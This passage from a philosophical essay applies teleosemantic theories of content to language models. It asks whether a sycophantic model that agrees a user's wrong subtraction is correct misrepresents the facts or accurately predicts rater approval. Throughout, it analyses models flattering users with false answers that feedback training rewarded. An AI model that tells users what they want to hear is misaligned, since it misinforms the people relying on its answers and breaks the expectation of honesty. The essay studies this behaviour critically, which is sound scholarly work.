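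The philosopher Paul Pietroski raises a different objection using an invented species, the kimu. A mutation gives these colour-blind creatures a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy the sensation and climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Natural selection favours the mutation for this reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf, and she accepts this result. Pietroski finds it implausible, because a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

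A model could be in the kimu's position. Suppose one of its states responds only to a match between an answer and the user's stated opinion, and training kept the state because raters liked such answers. On Millikan's theory, the state would represent approval even if nothing in the model could recognise a rater or predict how one would respond in an unfamiliar case. A critic could reasonably say that the state represents the match with the user's opinion, and that approval only explains why training kept it.

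### Who uses the representation

The comparison with food assumes that the consumer is inside the model, as the prey-catching system is inside the frog. Later stages of processing use the state to make some words more probable than others. Training kept those later stages when raters approved of the results, so approval looks like the condition they needed.

Identifying the consumer may not settle what a state represents, because the consumer's own function can be described in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that we can describe the system that turns a frog towards its prey as directing it towards food or towards small, dark, moving things. Someone could likewise say that the model's later processing has the function of printing true answers, and that it does this well enough to have won approval most of the time. On Millikan's view, a condition can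 count even if it did not always hold, as long as it held often enough for the consumer to benefit. The approval side's best reply is that false answers which raters liked were rewarded as much as true ones, whereas a frog gains nothing from snapping at a pellet.

Consumers can also be other creatures. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the splash represents danger. *Teleosemantics* also describes monkeys that run into trees on hearing one alarm call, look up on hearing another and look down on hearing a third. These are sensible responses to leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, and this fixes the truth condition of each call.

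If the consumer of a model's answer is the person who reads it, the case for truth content looks much stronger. Someone who had 18 euros and spent 12 needs the true difference to know what they can still afford. Their plans go wrong if the model outputs 5, even if they like that answer. A person who shows a model their poem may only want encouragement, but most uses of a factual answer depend on the facts. The rater is a reader too, and a rater whom developers have asked to pick out accurate answers also needs truth to do the job.

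Two differences weaken the comparison with beavers. First, the beavers that splash and the beavers that dive belong to one species, and evolution shaped the signal and the response together. No comparable process has adapted readers to language models, although developers have some reason to keep models whose answers customers find useful. Second, readers see only the sentence, never the internal state. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) applies Millikan's theory to models' outputs as part of a public language, and readers fit more naturally into an account of outputs. The sentence "18 − 12 is 5" may have truth content because of what readers use such sentences for, while the state that produced it may have approval content because of what the model's later processing used it for. We describe human flatterers in much this way, as saying something false while judging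 the listener accurately.

### Approval arrives after the answer

Writing about animal signals, Withrington adds to benefit-based theories the condition that what a signal represents must be among the causes that lead the sender to produce it. The beaver's splash can meet this condition because danger causes it. Withrington adapts the condition from Neander, who holds that a perceptual state represents what the perceptual system was selected for responding to. On Neander's view, the frog represents something small, dark and moving, because its visual system cannot respond to nutritional value. If a similar condition applies to states in a language model, a rater's approval seems to fail it, because approval comes only after the model has answered.

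Beliefs meet Withrington's condition better than approval does. People believed that 18 − 12 is 6 long before the model answered, and they wrote it down in the text the model was trained on. The raters themselves may not have written any of that text, but on such matters they mostly share the beliefs of the people who did. So the condition gives someone who rejects truth content a reason to prefer a form of belief content to approval content, which is the opposite of what the 1,000 answers suggested. It gives them no reason to reject truth content, since the facts about which city is in which country also helped cause what people wrote.

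A defender of approval content can reply that some states represent things that could not have caused them. Millikan's example is a thought about tomorrow. A forecast of approval could likewise be about approval that has not yet been given. Neander's own theory leaves room for this reply because it covers only perception. But the forecast still needs a basis in something already present, such as the user's stated opinion, and the worry about the kimu applies to that basis too.

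### When flattery counts as an error

If the states represent raters' approval, then a model represents correctly when its sycophantic answer wins approval. Many people will find this hard to accept, because sycophancy looks like a clear example of getting things wrong.

This view still leaves plenty to criticise in a sycophantic answer. The answer is false, it misinforms the user, and the developers may have wanted something else. A shop assistant who tells every customer that the coat suits them may be an excellent judge of what customers like to hear, and that skill is part of what people object to.

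The view also allows for error, which answers the more serious charge that it redefines whatever the model does as correct. If the states represent approval, 340 of the 1,000 answers are errors, only 60 fewer than if they represent truth. Of the 340, 280 are false answers that raters rejected, for example because the praise was so heavy that it annoyed them or because the answer agreed with a mistake they had spotted. The other 60 are true answers that raters disliked. The view therefore passes the test that the simple causal theory failed, because a state can occur when raters would not have given the approval it represents.

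Rater-belief content also allows error, though in different cases. On the numbers above, raters disbelieved 280 of the false answers they rejected and 40 of the true answers they rejected, and they knew that 30 of the false answers they approved were wrong. All 350 cases count as errors, including the 30 in which flattery succeeded. One can therefore say, without accepting truth content, that a sycophantic model sometimes misrepresents things even when it pleases its raters.

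Both views have to say whose approval or belief counts. Raters disagree, and if six out of ten would accept an answer, it is unclear whether a state that represents the answer as approved is correct. A defender might appeal to the majority or say that the state represents a probability of approval. The view that the states represent truth avoids this problem for subtraction, because the correct answer doesn't depend on who is asked.

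### Representing approval and wanting it

A state can represent approval without being a desire for approval. A shop assistant may know what a customer would like to hear and say something else. Similarly, a model might contain an accurate prediction that raters would dislike the answer "6" and still give that answer.

Forecasts and desires also fail differently. If raters dislike an answer, a forecast that they would approve of it was mistaken, but a desire for their approval was only unsatisfied and misrepresented nothing. The reply to the charge about error therefore depends on the state being a forecast rather than a desire.

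Wanting approval is also compatible with representing the facts. A student who cares only about marks still has to work out that 18 − 12 is 6, because the examiner knows the right answer. The desire for marks explains why the student does the sum, but the belief the student acts on is about numbers. Some models may be similar. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that feedback training can weaken the link between a model's claims and the facts without making the model represent those facts wrongly.

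David Papineau, who developed a version of teleosemantics at the same time as Millikan, ties beliefs and desires more closely together. On his theory, a desire is for whatever effect selection favoured it for producing, and a belief's truth condition is whatever must hold for the resulting action to satisfy the desire. If a desire for food and a certain belief send someone to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because going there would satisfy the desire only if food were there. Similarly, if a model desires approval, the belief-like state that leads it to print 5 is true only if printing 5 would win approval, so the desire would make the state's content about approval.

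But the same reasoning seems to imply that the student's belief about subtraction is a belief about the examiner. Papineau could answer that the student also uses that belief for much else, such as checking their change in a shop, and that all these actions would succeed only if the student had subtracted correctly. Much would then depend on how widely a model uses the state behind its answer. If it uses the same state to reply to a user and to work out the next line of a calculation, where a wrong number would spoil the result, approval of the reply is not enough to explain success in both.

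## The view that ratings do not settle the content

The arguments for truth content and for approval content both try to infer a single content from the history of what raters rewarded. But that history may not determine one, and the content may depend on something else instead. Pretraining shaped many of the model's states before any rater saw an answer, and the purposes of the people who build and use the model may set the standard for its states.

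### When truth and approval coincide

Suppose that raters approved every true answer during training and rejected every false one. The algorithm rewards approval, but one that rewarded truth would have made exactly the same updates and produced the same model. When a user later says that 18 − 12 is 5, the true answer and the answer raters would approve may differ for the first time. The model's earlier successes are equally consistent with its tracking truth and with its tracking approval.

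Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher and critic of teleosemantics, raised this problem about frogs. If flies and small, dark, moving things always went together where frogs evolved, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other. Fodor concluded that we could describe the frog's detector as being for either. If its content depends on which description we choose, teleosemantics has not explained how a state can have content without an interpreter.

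We can tell that the heart's function is pumping, not thumping, by asking which one caused the benefit. The same test can't tell us whether a model represents truth or approval, because both helped cause the reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the frog's case is similar, since its detector helped it by responding to small, dark, moving things and so getting it fed.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar suggested combining the two, so that the frog's state represents *small, dark, moving food*. For a language model, the combined content would be *this is true and raters would approve of it*. Both a sycophantic 5 and a correct 6 that a careless rater would reject would then be errors. In the example of 1,000 answers, only the 540 that were both true and approved would count as correct. The other 460 would be errors, compared with 400 under truth content and 340 under approval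 content, so the combination is not a neutral compromise.

Some defenders of teleosemantics accept that content is sometimes indeterminate. Daniel Dennett regarded this as harmless, and Papineau accepts it for creatures whose minds don't separate beliefs from desires. Accepting it here has limited consequences, because truth and approval match on 820 of the 1,000 answers. A state whose content is indeterminate between the two can still be definitely wrong, for example if the model gives a false answer that raters would also reject.

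This view gives no verdict on the other 180 answers, which include the successful flattery. It holds that there is no fact about whether the model that agreed with the user misrepresented the subtraction or correctly predicted what raters would like.

### New routes to the same fact

Dretske responded to the indeterminacy about what magnetic bacteria represent by requiring that a creature be able to keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, illustrates this with a kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight or sound and can learn new signs of them, such as a smell. The list of signs can keep growing, but they all indicate the snake, so on Dretske's view the rat's state represents the snake.

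Loewer objected that the rat's death completes the list. He was unsure whether Dretske could respond by appealing to signs that the rat could have learned but didn't.

Garson thinks the finite list is the wrong content even for one rat at one moment, because no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to that particular list. Rats have a mechanism whose function is to respond to whatever signs learning recruits, and the list records only what one rat happened to learn. Garson therefore thinks Dretske was mistaken to speak as if the state had a second, temporary content given by the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it controversial whether learning of this kind solves the problem.

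Dretske and Garson were writing about animals, so applying the remedy to feedback training goes beyond what they proposed. Loewer's objection would arise sooner for a language model than for a rat, because developers usually stop changing a model's parameters once they release it. Even then, the list may not be quite complete, because a released model can apparently still pick up new connections within a conversation. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention an experiment in which models learned to match colour words to numerical colour codes from a few examples in the prompt.

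Developers could vary the graders during training. For example, they could train one model on subtraction, using a calculator program and several raters to grade its answers, and keep adding graders that each judge answers by a different method.

If all the graders are competent, each route from the facts to the training update depends on whether the answer is true, but no particular rater's tastes affect every route. A charming tone, for example, might win over one rater but would not change a calculator's result. This is an improvement on training with a single group of raters, where every route runs through the same people.

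The problem for the truth view is that every route also has something else in common. Each rewarded answer was one that *this grader rewards*, where "this grader" refers to a different person or program each time. This holds however many graders the developers add. If they add a rater who hates to see users contradicted, some rewarded answers will be false, but every one will still be an answer that *this grader rewards*.

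A defender of truth content could object that this phrase is really a list, since passing a calculator's check and pleasing a tired rater have little in common except that both earn a reward. Garson discusses a rule from the philosopher Peter Schulte that would support this objection. Under the rule, a perceptual state represents its most natural normal cause, meaning the one least like a list. But Garson rejects the rule as ad hoc, and his own answer to Loewer relies on a function with "whatever" in its description. If a rat's mechanism can have the function of responding to whatever signs learning recruits, it is hard to see why a model's mechanism couldn't have the function of producing whatever the current grader rewards.

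I think the defender should ask whether the model can tell its graders apart. Suppose that nine graders in ten reward 6 when a user has said 5, and the tenth rewards 5. If nothing in the prompt reveals which grader will score the answer, the model's best policy is to answer 6 every time, which earns 90% of the rewards. Training can't have selected a state for responding to differences between graders if the state never responded to them. The remaining alternative to truth is then *what graders would mostly reward*, which coincides with truth as long as most graders are competent. In practice, prompts often contain clues. A request for code suggests an automated test, while a request for feedback on a poem suggests a human reader. Variation among graders therefore supports truth content most strongly when the model can't tell who is grading it.

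### Whether the indeterminacy matters

Coelho Mollo and Millière's dismissal of worries about determinacy does no damage to their own argument, because truth and approval both lie outside language.

The choice is harder to leave open in practice. Suppose a company wants to stop its mathematics tutor from agreeing with pupils' mistakes. Its engineers have found the state behind the 5, and one proposes making that state more accurate. If the state represents the difference between the numbers, this is good advice, because a more accurate state would register 6 whatever the pupil had said. If it represents what raters would approve of, the same advice could make the tutor better at flattery. The engineers would then need to change how the rest of the model uses the state, or retrain the model with raters who dislike flattery.

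Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that scientists should ascribe whichever content best explains how the model works. Neander defends her account of the frog partly because it suits explanations of what the animal's visual system can do. This approach is sensible, but it makes determinacy a question for scientists to answer and gives no reason to dismiss it. The engineers could also avoid the word "represents" and describe how the state responds to different prompts. That might be enough to repair the tutor, but they would still not know whether the state had been wrong.

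### Content from pretraining

Ratings may come too late in training to settle what a model's states represent. Pretraining has already produced states that respond to numbers, cities and much else, and feedback training may change only what the model does with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the claim about pretraining in their "argument from pre-training", which they restrict to limited domains and consider more controversial than their argument from human preferences.

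They begin by distinguishing proximate from ultimate functions. A pretrained model's proximate function is to predict the next token. In doing so, it may also serve an ultimate function that involves the world, such as describing a situation accurately. It is hard to explain how pretraining could select for anything beyond prediction, since the algorithm measures only prediction.

They answer that people have far more ways of expressing facts than there are facts to express. Suppose a body of text expresses each of 1,000 subtractions in 500 ways, such as "eighteen take away twelve" or a story in which twelve of eighteen party guests leave early. A model that memorised every sentence would have to store 500,000 of them. A model that stored the 1,000 results and the 500 phrasings separately would need only 1,500 items, and a model that learned to subtract would need fewer still. Training therefore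 favours states that track the fact behind the phrasings.

Coelho Mollo and Millière connect this with the mathematical result that the better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to encode it. With a suitable code, a token that the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Pretraining reduces this same quantity, apart from the base of the logarithm. They argue that when text comes from a structured part of the world, the most efficient way to compress it reflects the causes that produced the text.

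Their main evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a grid, and they flip any line of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. A move is legal only if it traps at least one disc. The training data contained only lists of moves from past games, with no rules and no mention of a board.

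Nanda and colleagues nevertheless found the state of the board in the model's activations, in patterns that mark each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. This suits the task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both colours. When they altered the activations so that a square marked "yours" became "mine", the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The model was therefore using this information to make its predictions, which a classifier that only reads the information from the activations could not have shown.

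Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that pretraining gave these states the function of tracking the board, because tracking it helped the model predict legal moves in many different games. When the researchers switched a square in the model's internal state, the altered state misrepresented the game. Human raters had no part in setting the standard by which it was wrong. A similar argument seems likely to work for subtraction, because its rules are as fixed as Othello's.

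But the argument has a weakness. The list of moves completely determines the position, so Othello states that track the board also track what the earlier moves imply. One could describe them as a summary of the text instead of a representation of a board. Both descriptions fit whenever the transcript is accurate, so the content of the states is indeterminate, as it was between truth and approval.

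In ordinary writing, a sentence's causes include its writer's beliefs. Someone who writes "18 − 12 = 5" may have made a mistake or be joking. A model that compresses text by tracking its causes would need to track writers' beliefs and intentions as well as the facts. Cojocariu objects more broadly that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals without language, which selection shaped for tasks such as feeding and fleeing, and that it is no longer persuasive when training selects a system for adequate language.

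A defender can reply that correct answers agree with one another more than mistakes do. Suppose 1,000 people work out 18 − 12, and 950 write 6 while the others write 4, 5, 7 or 16. A model can predict most of these answers by computing the true difference and allowing for a few careless writers, without a separate account of what each person believed. The true difference therefore has a special role in explaining the model's success, at least for arithmetic. The reply is weaker for popular misconceptions, where many writers make the same mistake and their shared belief predicts the text better than the fact does.

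### What feedback could change

Even if pretraining gave some states the function of tracking facts, feedback training might have given them a new one. People who think feedback changed only how models use these states can point out that developers penalise large changes during feedback training. Adjusting how a model uses an existing state is also often easier for the algorithm than building a replacement. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* mentions a 2019 finding that fine-tuning affects a model's first layers less than its later ones. That finding predates today's feedback-trained chatbots, but it is consistent with the view that feedback changed only how the states are used, as is some evidence that models carried signals of error before feedback training.

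A shop's sales records are a rough comparison. The owner may keep them to decide how much stock to order, and later use them to pick flattering figures for an advertisement. The entries still record sales, and the owner could not pick figures so effectively if they didn't. Likewise, a state that represents the difference as 6 could still do so after the model starts printing a different answer.

Grindrod objects that preference tuning is too marginal to create content. One could infer from this that pretraining created whatever content there is and that feedback only rearranged it, which would support this view. Grindrod does not draw that conclusion. He also doubts that pretraining gives internal states this kind of content, and looks to public language for the meaning of a model's outputs.

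Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a procedure can introduce a new standard of correctness even if it barely improves a model's performance. They add that if an untrained model had the same parameters as a trained one by chance, its states would lack content, but even brief fine-tuning would begin to give them content.

This reply answers Grindrod, but it also creates a problem for the view that pretraining ultimately determines content. If a short period of training can create content, it can presumably also replace it. Theories that base function on recent selection would favour feedback training, because it comes after pretraining.

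The best answer is to look at why feedback training kept a particular state. When users offer no opinion, a competent rater rewards the correct difference, and a state that tracks the difference helps the model produce it. Feedback training would then have kept the state for the same contribution it made in pretraining, which gives no reason to think its content changed. But a state that determines whether the model answers 6 or the user's number may owe much of its present role to feedback, because raters rewarded that choice directly. So pretraining could have settled the content of the first state but not that of the second, which is closer to the assertion.

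### Content from people's purposes

In training, a true answer was a means of winning raters' approval, but developers often collected that approval in order to get accurate answers. If the developers' purpose sets the standard, a false answer is a failure even if every rater liked it.

People already think about simpler machines in this way. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes the coin detector in an American drinks machine, which enters the same state when someone inserts a US quarter or one of certain worthless metal slugs. Dennett holds that the device is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters or slugs, only because its designers, builders, owners and users share the intention that it detect quarters, and that this is why accepting a slug counts as a mistake.

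Dennett then imagines someone moving the machine to Panama. American mints struck some of Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard machines can't tell the two apart. The detector responds to the same coins as before, but now accepting a US quarter is the mistake. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts is already a correct detection. If the machine reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, even though its inner workings are the same.

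*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, develops a theory of this kind for AI systems. It proposes replacing etiological functions, which come from a history of selection, with "deployment functions". A system's deployment functions are the things people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded something else.

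It is less obvious how people's purposes could give functions to a model's internal states, since nobody designed those states individually. The philosopher C. Hurshman has argued that they can't, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what the parts of an opaque network do. The abstract's counterexample is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater partly because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the structures helped it do so. According to the abstract, forming them was therefore the minerals' function.

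On this view, a component has the deployment function of doing *F* if doing *F* is how it contributes to what people deploy the system to do. If a state in an arithmetic chatbot helps it to answer correctly by carrying information about the difference between two numbers, then carrying that information is the state's deployment function. When the difference is 6 and a user's remark pushes the state from 6 to 5, the state misrepresents the difference. However often raters rewarded agreement with users during training, that does not make agreement a success, because the standard comes from what people now deploy the chatbot to do.

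The abstract claims a further advantage over history-based theories. Researchers who study the internals of AI models usually want to predict failures and make the models more useful. They judge success by the tasks people now give the models, which may differ from the roles that training stabilised. This seems right for an engineer who wants to know whether a tutor's state is failing. But an engineer who wants to know why the tutor flatters its pupils also needs the history, because the difference between the tutor's job and what raters rewarded may explain the flattery.

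The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that functions that depend on mental states cannot explain without circularity how content first arises. Deployment functions depend on people's intentions, so they face this problem. Their defenders can accept this and apply the theory only to artefacts, but they then need a different theory for the people who make the artefacts. They also give up some of the independence from human interpretation that Coelho Mollo and Millière wanted, although they still don't need anyone to interpret the individual states.

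I think it is harder to identify what a component contributes. Suppose the state behind the 5 forecasts what raters would approve of. When the user has given no opinion, competent raters approve of correct answers, so the state helps the chatbot answer correctly by forecasting approval. Under the rule, forecasting approval would then be the state's deployment function. When a user says 5 and the state correctly forecasts that raters would like agreement, the state performs that function even though the chatbot fails at its job. The company's purpose explains why the sycophantic answer is an error, but it doesn't show that anything inside the model misrepresents the numbers.

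A defender could respond that a good factual chatbot needs a state that tracks the difference, and that a state that predicts approval is a poor substitute. But this criticizes the design without showing that the existing state has the function of the missing one. If the Romans had used a mineral that resisted fracture in some other way, forming plates would not have been its function, even if plates would have worked better. The theory therefore still depends on finding out how a particular model produces its correct answers.

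### Whose purpose counts

The definition of deployment functions mentions people who design, deploy or use a system, and these people may want different things. A developer may want accurate answers, a company that builds a product on the model may want customers to return, and a user may want reassurance. Since any of these purposes can give the chatbot a function, it can have several. A chatbot that agrees that 18 − 12 is 5 would then fail its function of giving accurate answers but perhaps fulfil another, such as reassuring the user.

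If the user's intentions took priority in deciding what a model represents, errors would too easily count as successes. Ruyant, who asks what scientific models and maps represent before turning to language models, gives the example of someone trying to find their way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon. The map doesn't represent Brussels just because its owner wants it to. Ruyant concludes that norms of appropriate use, which can come from makers, institutions or established practice, determine what such things represent. By the same reasoning, an arithmetic tutor doesn't become a device for agreeing with people just because a user only wants to hear that they are right.

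Makers' norms do not straightforwardly lead to truth content, however. Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of "appropriate" linguistic productions constructed by its makers, and that treating its outputs as direct representations of the world is a misuse. If the makers' idea of an appropriate answer includes agreeing with customers, the 5 could belong to that class. Ruyant's conclusion is about the model as a whole and leaves open what its internal states represent.

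Sometimes one purpose is subordinate to another. A company may want its tutor to be pleasant, but only in how it corrects pupils, so an answer of 5 is still an error however pleasant the tone. But a company might use the same model in both a tutoring service and a companion app meant to make people feel good. If deployment alone settles what a state represents, the same internal state could be wrong about the subtraction in the tutor but not in the companion, much as the standard for the drinks machine changed in Panama.

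A single product can create the same conflict. Suppose a company advertises accurate answers but finds that customers stay longer with a version that agrees with them, so it keeps that version. The advertisement gives customers grounds to call the 5 a mistake. But keeping the agreeable version for this reason gives the model a second purpose, and the definition of deployment functions does not rank the two purposes.

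## What sycophantic errors can show about content

What a model's state represents may be fixed by rewards, pretraining or people's purposes, but the model's answers don't reveal any of these. When a model agrees that 18 − 12 is 5, the answer could come from a state that misrepresents the facts or from one that accurately represents what would be approved. False answers can therefore provide only indirect evidence of what a state represents.

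### Identical models with different histories

Coelho Mollo and Millière show how wide the gap is with two thought experiments based on Swampman. In this example from philosophy, lightning strikes a swamp and the matter there happens to form a perfect duplicate of a living person.

*Swamp LLM* is an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a fully trained one. Given a user's mistaken subtraction, both models assign the same probability to each possible next word. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained model's states represent nothing, because no chain of testimony connects them to the world and no selection has given them a function. Nothing therefore makes the model's answers successes or failures.

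In *Lucky Pre-Training*, the model that matches the fully trained one by chance has only been pretrained, so its states can have only the content that pretraining can give them. Suppose that, in the fully trained model, the state behind the 5 represents approval because of raters' rewards. The lucky model would print the same 5 from the same activations, but its state would not represent approval, because no rater had ever judged its answers.

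Identical models with different histories could also arise without an unlikely coincidence. Imagine two teams that start from the same pretrained model and use direct preference optimization on the same pairs of answers to subtraction problems. One team lets a calculator program pick the better answer in each pair. The other asks careful people, who pick the correct answer every time. The two lists of choices are the same, so with the same settings the teams get models with the same parameters, which no test could tell apart. But if what a model represents depends on its training history, the second team's model might represent human approval, while the first team's hardly could, since no person approved any of its answers.

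Some people would rather drop the claim that content depends on history. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, distinguishes things that some process has optimised from things whose structure merely looks optimised. If structure is enough for meaning, identical models have identical contents, and their behaviour is more direct evidence of what their states represent. But gas particles that happened to spell "1+1=2" for an instant would then also mean something. One commenter replies that the particles lack a mechanism that produces the message, whereas Swampman has a full set of mechanisms for producing and using representations. He concedes, though, that without a history it may be unclear which user of a state determines its content. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers outside teleosemantics also think physical duplicates can differ in content,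 for example because their surroundings differ.

If what a model represents depends on its history, its behaviour is still useful evidence, because real models get their parameters from training and not by chance. A consistent habit of agreeing with users suggests that something in training encouraged agreement. Behaviour can also reveal the mechanism that training produced, such as whether a model that gives the wrong answer to a subtraction problem first computes the right one.

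### Three patterns of error

How much a false answer reveals depends on the pattern it belongs to and on how training treated that pattern.

Some mistakes are scattered, as when a model answers 5 on one occasion and 7 on another, whatever the user has said. In a commentary on *The evolution of misbelief* by McKay and Dennett (2009), Millikan explains why such failures matter little. A barnacle may wave its foot through the water 110 times and catch nothing before it picks up a meal on the next wave, but the foot is still for catching food. Scattered wrong answers are equally compatible with a state that tracks the facts unreliably and one that forecasts approval unreliably.

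Other mistakes are systematic even though training penalised them. Suppose a model never learns to borrow when it subtracts, so it always gives 52 − 18 as 46 instead of 34. Raters mark the answer down every time, but the model keeps giving it. McKay and Dennett mention a similar mistake in human vision: a straight stick looks bent where it enters water. Our eyes are working normally, but evolution has not equipped us to correct for the way water bends light. The answer 46 is an error under truth content because it is false, and under approval content because raters dislike it, so it gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis.

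Systematic mistakes raise a general difficulty for theories like Dretske's and Millikan's. Mendelovici's *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (2012) argues that these theories struggle to allow for a state that is always wrong in the same way, as our experiences of colour would be if objects had no colours. Artiga's *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics* (2013) replies that teleosemantics can accommodate most such cases and that the rest are no objection to it. Mendelovici's *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (2016) maintains that failing to allow for them is a problem. The dispute has little bearing on ordinary sycophancy, because a model that answers 5 to match a user's opinion will often give the correct answer, 6, when the user has offered none. A state in the model could have acquired the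 function of tracking the facts from the many correct answers in its history.

Systematic mistakes favour approval content only if training rewarded them. If raters repeatedly chose the agreeable 5, those false answers help explain why the states behind them survived training, which is not true of the persistent 46. We would expect rewarded falsehoods to preserve these states if the states have approval content, but if they have truth content, we need a further explanation of why training kept them for producing falsehoods.

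A model's answers alone may not show whether a habit was rewarded or penalised, since rewarded and penalised habits can look equally consistent. The model may also have learned to agree with people from conversations in its pretraining text, in which case raters might have rewarded a habit that would have been there anyway. Millikan warns against a similar mistake about evolution, which is to assume that a common and useful error is common *because* it is useful. Inferring approval content therefore depends on evidence about what raters chose and how those choices changed the model.

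### Alarms that mostly misfire

A falsehood that brings a benefit can still be a misrepresentation, so rewarded mistakes don't by themselves settle what a model represents. The usual example is predator alarms, which can be worth having even if most of them are false.

Suppose an animal uses 1 unit of energy when it runs away and loses 100 when it stays put and a predator is there. It should then run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. If a rustle in the grass means a 5% chance, the animal should run at every rustle, even though 19 out of 20 alarms will be false. Those 19 alarms are still misrepresentations. The alarm system exists because of the one that is true, and without predators it would only waste energy.

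This case supports truth content less than it seems to. McKay and Dennett discuss smoke detectors, which manufacturers also bias towards false alarms. A detector that caught every fire without false alarms would be better still, so buyers only tolerate the false alarms. Rewarded flattery is different because, if raters preferred the 5, a model that answered 6 would have earned less. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, each of the 120 false answers that raters approved earned a reward, whereas a false alarm about a predator earns nothing. The alarms show that a state can represent the facts and still be wrong most of the time, but not that it can do so when training rewarded it for being wrong.

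McKay and Dennett also question whether the animal needs to represent a predator at all. People look both ways before crossing an empty road because a car *might* be coming, even though they don't believe one is. An animal could follow a policy of running when in doubt. Similarly, a language model might print the user's number because of a policy of deferring to users, without misrepresenting the subtraction.

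The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss reply in another commentary on the article that even if evolution could work without false beliefs, that doesn't show it did. The bias could enter anywhere between perception and action, and they think experiments are needed to find out where. The same is true of a language model's bias towards the user's opinion.

### False beliefs that pay

McKay and Dennett then look for false beliefs that are helpful in themselves. They set aside delusions, religious belief and self-deception, mostly because the evidence that they help is weak or because they look like by-products of something else. Their best candidates are positive illusions, the inflated views people have of themselves, their families and their prospects. One study they describe followed men diagnosed with AIDS in the 1980s. Those who accepted their likely death most realistically typically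 died nine months earlier than those who accepted it least, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, symptoms and several other predictors.

McKay and Dennett treat the patient's hope of recovery as false, because they define a belief as a state that endorses some state of affairs as actual, and the patient is not going to recover. If a belief's content were simply whatever made it beneficial, the hope might instead represent *hoping will help me*, and it would be true. The hope's falsehood isn't what makes it beneficial, since the same hope could help a patient whose prospects really were excellent. This account keeps the ordinary truth condition only because McKay and Dennett assume it from the start, whereas people disagree about the truth condition in the case of the language model.

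They do say something about when such an assumption is justified. They would see no reason to call a patient's rosy assessment a false belief if only the systems that regulate the stress response used it, because it would then be a local adjustment. They call it a belief when it informs the whole person, including the patient's answers to a questionnaire. By this standard, the case that the state behind the 5 misrepresents the subtraction is stronger if the model also uses that state elsewhere.

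Millikan is sceptical even of positive illusions. She accepts that some mechanism could use a belief for a purpose unrelated to its truth, but she thinks nobody has found convincing evidence of this. She also asks why evolution would correct weak motivation with false beliefs instead of improving the motivation.

Papineau discusses a harder case in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, harder because selection directly favours the false belief. Suppose evolution has disposed people to believe before a battle that they won't be injured, even when they probably will be, because the belief stops them flinching. If a belief's truth condition is the circumstance in which it is biologically supposed to occur, the belief *I won't be injured* would seem to be true of many people who are about to be injured. Papineau attributes this objection to the philosopher Ned Block, among others.

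Papineau answers by distinguishing a belief's normal purpose from any special purposes it has. The normal purpose of beliefs is to guide actions so that they satisfy desires. He illustrates this with Cuthbert Coward, who would much rather stay unhurt than win. If someone persuades Cuthbert that he is safe, he may join the fight and be wounded, which is what he most wanted to avoid. The false belief has served the special purpose of making him fight, but only a true one could have served the normal purpose of keeping him unhurt. Papineau bases content on the normal purpose, so on his account the belief is false.

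A defender of truth content could say the same about flattery. The normal purpose of the state that tracks the difference would be to supply the right number whenever an answer or a further calculation depends on it, and pleasing raters who like agreement would be a special purpose. This is plausible if the model also uses the state when the user has given no opinion, but much less plausible if training kept the state only because it matched answers to users' opinions. In that case the state has no other purpose that its false answers could frustrate, so Papineau's distinction cannot give it truth content.

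The philosopher Keith Frankish proposes a test that might help identify a state's role. He suspects that some positive illusions are not beliefs, and that people adopt them as a policy because they are comforting. If so, people should abandon them when offered a large enough reward for accuracy. Researchers could similarly tell a model that only accuracy counts and see whether its answer changes from 5 to 6. A change would suggest that the model could already have given the right answer. It would not rule out approval content, because a state that predicts the grader's approval should also lead to 6 once the model has been told that the grader wants accuracy.

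### How far a rewarded error should move us

Useful falsehoods make rewarded mistakes less surprising under truth content, but such mistakes are still more to be expected under approval content. Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the pattern under approval content ÷ probability of the pattern under truth content)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose someone thinks the two hypotheses equally likely, then learns that a model systematically agrees with users' mistakes and that raters rewarded it for doing so. They give this pattern a probability of 0.8 under approval content and 0.4 under truth content. Because the pattern is twice as likely under approval content, even odds become two to one in its favour, a probability of about 67%. Someone who began at four to one in favour of truth content would still favour it,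 at two to one. Scattered mistakes would be about equally likely under both hypotheses, so the odds would barely change.

The 0.8 means that about 80% of the training histories that would give a state approval content would also produce this pattern. The figure describes histories because, on a historical theory, content is not a hidden cause that pushes a model towards flattery.

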